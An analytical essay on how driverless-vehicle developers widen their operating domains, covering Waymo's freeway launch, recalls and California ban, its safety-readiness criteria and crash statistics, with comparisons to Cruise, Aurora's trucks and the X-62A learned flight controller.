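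The record leaves out freeway driving, the step that later caused the most trouble. Waymo had permission to use freeways by January 2024, but it first offered freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports. It launched them simultaneously in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, around the clock, but at first only for riders who had opted in to new features.

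The permits don't record growth in exposure. Waymo was giving tens of thousands of paid rides a week in San Francisco in January 2024, and more than 450,000 a week across four states two years later. Its recall filings covered 3,067 vehicles in late 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. By then it served 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

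### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo decides internally whether a step is safe enough to take. According to its *Safe to Deploy*, it applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria behind the review. Each review covers one release for a specific vehicle, domain, set of locations and deployment size.

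Six of the twelve criteria concern the engineering process: system safety, cybersecurity, verification, risk management, the handling of reported bugs, and monitoring in the field. The other six concern driving: avoiding collisions that other people start, predicted collision risk, needless stops, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and high-severity situations. Three of the twelve are especially relevant to a new domain such as freeways.

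To assess predicted collision risk, Waymo estimates how many collisions of each severity the release would have per million miles. It combines real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended, then compares the result with a human collision rate adjusted to the same conditions. A developer adding freeways would need a freeway benchmark, because human drivers crash less often per mile there than on city streets. Most of the data from earlier service would come from city streets, so the estimate would depend heavily on test drives and simulation.

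The high-severity assessment starts from a list of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury. On a freeway, these might include a stationary car after a bend or workers in a closed lane. Waymo also tracks how often it discovers new ones. If freeway tests keep revealing them, the list is probably incomplete, even if the car handles the listed situations well.

After launch, staff monitor the service in the field for risks that nobody had accepted beforehand, and they can suspend all or part of it. Through this monitoring, they have to catch whatever the other two criteria missed.

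A Safety Board makes the final decision and can approve a release with conditions. It can exclude weather such as dense fog from the domain, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage, or allot more of it to some cities than others. Favarò and colleagues use rainfall to explain the last option, since two cities may share one written domain but have very different storms.

The paper gives no numerical thresholds. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They combine the criteria by judgement rather than by formula, and failing a single criterion doesn't always block a release, although they say single events have blocked releases in the past. All nine authors work at Waymo. The framework is sensible, and few companies have published as much, but an outsider can't use it to tell whether the freeway release passed comfortably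 or narrowly.

### A year on the freeways

The public record of what happened next comes mainly from recalls. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and can fix most faults with a software update, so these recalls don't require taking vehicles to a garage.

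NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the first freeway problem. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Five more events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The next day the company restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and reopening freeways on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one.

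The repair did not last. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise freeway lane closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall documents in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off area on 9 November, and the company added more limits over the next two days.

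On 11 November, one day short of a year after the public launch, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California. It cited three cars that entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying the incursions happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

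The order remains in force until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, the company can test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, while it was still working on the repair.

The November recall covers a period that began about 14 weeks after the June reopening. Even if no car entered a closed lane during those weeks, the confidence horizon would have been short. An engineer who gave the repair a 50% chance of having removed the fault could have been 95% confident of only about 20 more days without such an entry, or fewer if the fleet was growing.

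The narrowing on 6 November failed because the software misidentified which lanes were closed, a problem that probably arises elsewhere. A car can follow a "no freeways" rule with a map, but a "no closed lanes" rule requires current information about closures. Waymo could plan around closures it learned of in advance, but not around a lane that a patrol car had just blocked.

### Floods, school buses and hand signals

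On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio, Texas.

The same day, Waymo restricted its whole fleet at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and map changes while a software repair was still in development. In May it paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions had apparently not been enough. California's permit allowed "all rain" throughout, although Waymo had narrowed the conditions in which its cars ran.

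Some Waymo cars developed a fault around school buses without any widening of where they could operate. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it then wrongly classified some cars as being in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this explanation, which came from Waymo, and lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

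Waymo responded only with a software update, which it installed on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

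The second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car had stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, then set off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

| Problem | Waymo narrowed operation? | Waymo changed the software? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | No | Yes | NHTSA is investigating violations after the repair |
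| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Yes, the same day | Still in development in May | Further pauses in Georgia and Texas |
| Freeway construction, April and May 2026 | Yes, twice | Yes, in June | More cars entered closed lanes from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Yes, in stages | Still in development in late November | No driverless freeway service |
| Police hand signals, May 2026 | None reported | Yes, by November | Too recent to judge |

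In both the school-bus and construction faults, the software prioritized a reasonable goal, such as not blocking a bus or avoiding another hazard, over a more important one. Separate tests of each goal could have missed this, because the fault appears only when the goals conflict. New domains create new conflicts of this kind, and judging by the August 2025 release, new software can also create them in an old domain.

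### What the crash comparisons measure

Waymo says none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, so they don't appear in its best-known evidence, which compares its crash rates with those of human drivers.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the largest peer-reviewed comparison to date by crash type, covering 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles through January 2025. They matched the human benchmark to the same cities, road types and kinds of vehicle. Waymo cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes there in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the 11 crash types. Waymo later reported a rate of crashes with serious injuries 91% below the human rate over 127 million miles through September 2025.

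These differences are large, and even the cautious ends of the intervals favour Waymo. The researchers worked for Waymo and the company supplied the mileage, but the crash reports came from a federal database that anyone can check. The *Los Angeles Times* article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles fell.

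But the comparisons provide almost no evidence about freeways, the newest domain. Both sets of miles ended before the public freeway launch, and in January 2026 Waymo still described its published benchmark as a surface-street benchmark. Waymo gives some results by city, which helps in judging geographic expansion. But a city's average combines streets the cars have used for years with newly added ones, and dry afternoons with wet nights.

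A fleet's average crash rate can hide poor performance in a new domain. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, while a fleet drives 95 million miles in its old domain at a rate of 0.8 and 5 million in a new one at a rate of 6. The fleet would have 106 crashes in 100 million miles, more than 70% below the human rate, even though its rate in the new domain is 50% above the human rate. A developer could reveal this difference by publishing miles and crashes separately for each domain, starting from the date it opened.

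### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, started its paid service in San Francisco in 2022 with 30 cars, which ran only late at night and at no more than 30 mph. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. The city's fire department had already complained that driverless cars had gotten in the way of its crews dozens of times. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

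On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, but because of that error, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safe injured her further.

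On 24 October, 75 days after the expansion, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. One of its reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

The crash is weak evidence that Cruise expanded too fast. In its recall documents, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so by its own estimate the chance of at least one such crash was between 5% and 39%, with or without the August approval. The complaints from the fire department and the collision with the fire engine were better warnings, because they pointed to a recurring weakness around emergency crews.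 The suspension also depended on what Cruise told the regulator, which no test of the car would have measured.

### Aurora's trucks

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, widened its domain in a more orderly sequence. Its lorries first hauled about 10,000 loads over three million miles under human supervision. At the end of April 2025, it began driverless runs on one motorway route in Texas, between Dallas and Houston, by day and in good weather. It added night driving that summer and a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, in the autumn. In early 2026, it added more routes and extended driverless runs to rain, fog and strong wind.

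Adding night driving on a route the trucks already drove by day was a good step because it changed only one condition. Bad weather came late in the sequence, although it severely limits a freight business, whose customers expect deliveries on wet days too.

Three things make Aurora's record harder to interpret. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora said that the observer did not drive, but runs with someone aboard who can take over in an emergency are a weaker test of driverless operation. The distances were also short. Aurora reported 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025 with no collision for which its system was responsible. At 95% confidence, that implies fewer than one such collision per 33,000 miles or so, but it is too little driving to show much about fatal crashes. Finally, the account of each step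 comes from Aurora itself, because Texas did not require a permit for driverless trucks when the service began.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, flew it 21 times with controllers trained by machine learning. Two safety pilots were aboard and could disconnect the learned controller and fly the aircraft themselves. Software also limited what the controller could do, much as in the Simplex design.

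The team widened the range of manoeuvres between flights. The learned controller first flew defensively against a piloted F-16, then flew attacks in which the two aircraft approached nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 mph. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights, so the flights don't form a record for any one version.

DARPA reported that during the dogfights the pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the controller. Even if that were true of all 21 flights, it would show with 95% confidence only that pilots need the switch on fewer than about 13% of flights. DARPA's statement also does not cover the automatic limits, which can act before a pilot decides to. Counting how often those limits intervened on each flight would show how close the controller came to the edge of its permitted envelope, and whether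 it came closer as the manoeuvres became harder.

The programme still shows that a team can change a learned controller quickly in a dangerous setting when the protection around it stays the same. A taxi company can't use this arrangement for long, because its business depends on removing the safety driver.

### Step size, warning signs and stepping back

The amount of new permission a step required turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty. The November 2025 amendment opened large parts of California to Waymo, but none of the recalls describes a fault specific to the streets it added. Freeway driving required no new permission in 2025, yet it led to two recalls and a ban. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three cities at once, and these included driving through planned closures, around cones that workers had just put out, and in traffic being slowed by police. Starting in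 one city by day, on stretches with no planned roadworks, would have been a smaller step, though perhaps too small to reveal the problem.

Warnings came before each regulator acted, and most were events without injuries. They also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars that run the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same row of cones, so the seven in May were not independent failures. A single cause also affected many cars in December 2025, when Waymo cars shut down in the streets during a power cut in San Francisco.

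Waymo sometimes restricted its service quickly, acting on the same day as the flood and within a day of the events that led to each restriction in April and May. It was slower in the autumn, when up to five weeks passed between the first closed-lane entry and the first restriction. Full restrictions also worked better than partial ones. Partial restrictions allowed further failures on flooded streets and in closed lanes, while a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But keeping cars off freeways worsens service for every passenger whose route would have used one.

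None of these companies widened its domain as an experiment, so it is hard to say what the staging itself achieved. Waymo and Cruise received their approvals on the same day in the same city, and only Waymo is still operating. But they differed in software, fleet, experience and candour towards the regulator, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Nobody knows how many crashes Waymo would have had if it had opened freeways in 2024, or how often human drivers enter the same closed lanes.

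Developers could produce better evidence with little extra work by randomizing their rollouts. Waymo, for example, could have randomly chosen either Phoenix or Los Angeles to get freeway service in November, started the other three months later, and compared the two cities in between. Two cities are too few for a firm conclusion, but the company could do the same with dozens of freeway sections. It already releases new software to part of its fleet first, as Favarò and colleagues describe. If it chose those cars at random and published how often cars in each group braked hard, entered closed lanes and crashed, outsiders could see what each release changed, at least for events common enough to compare.
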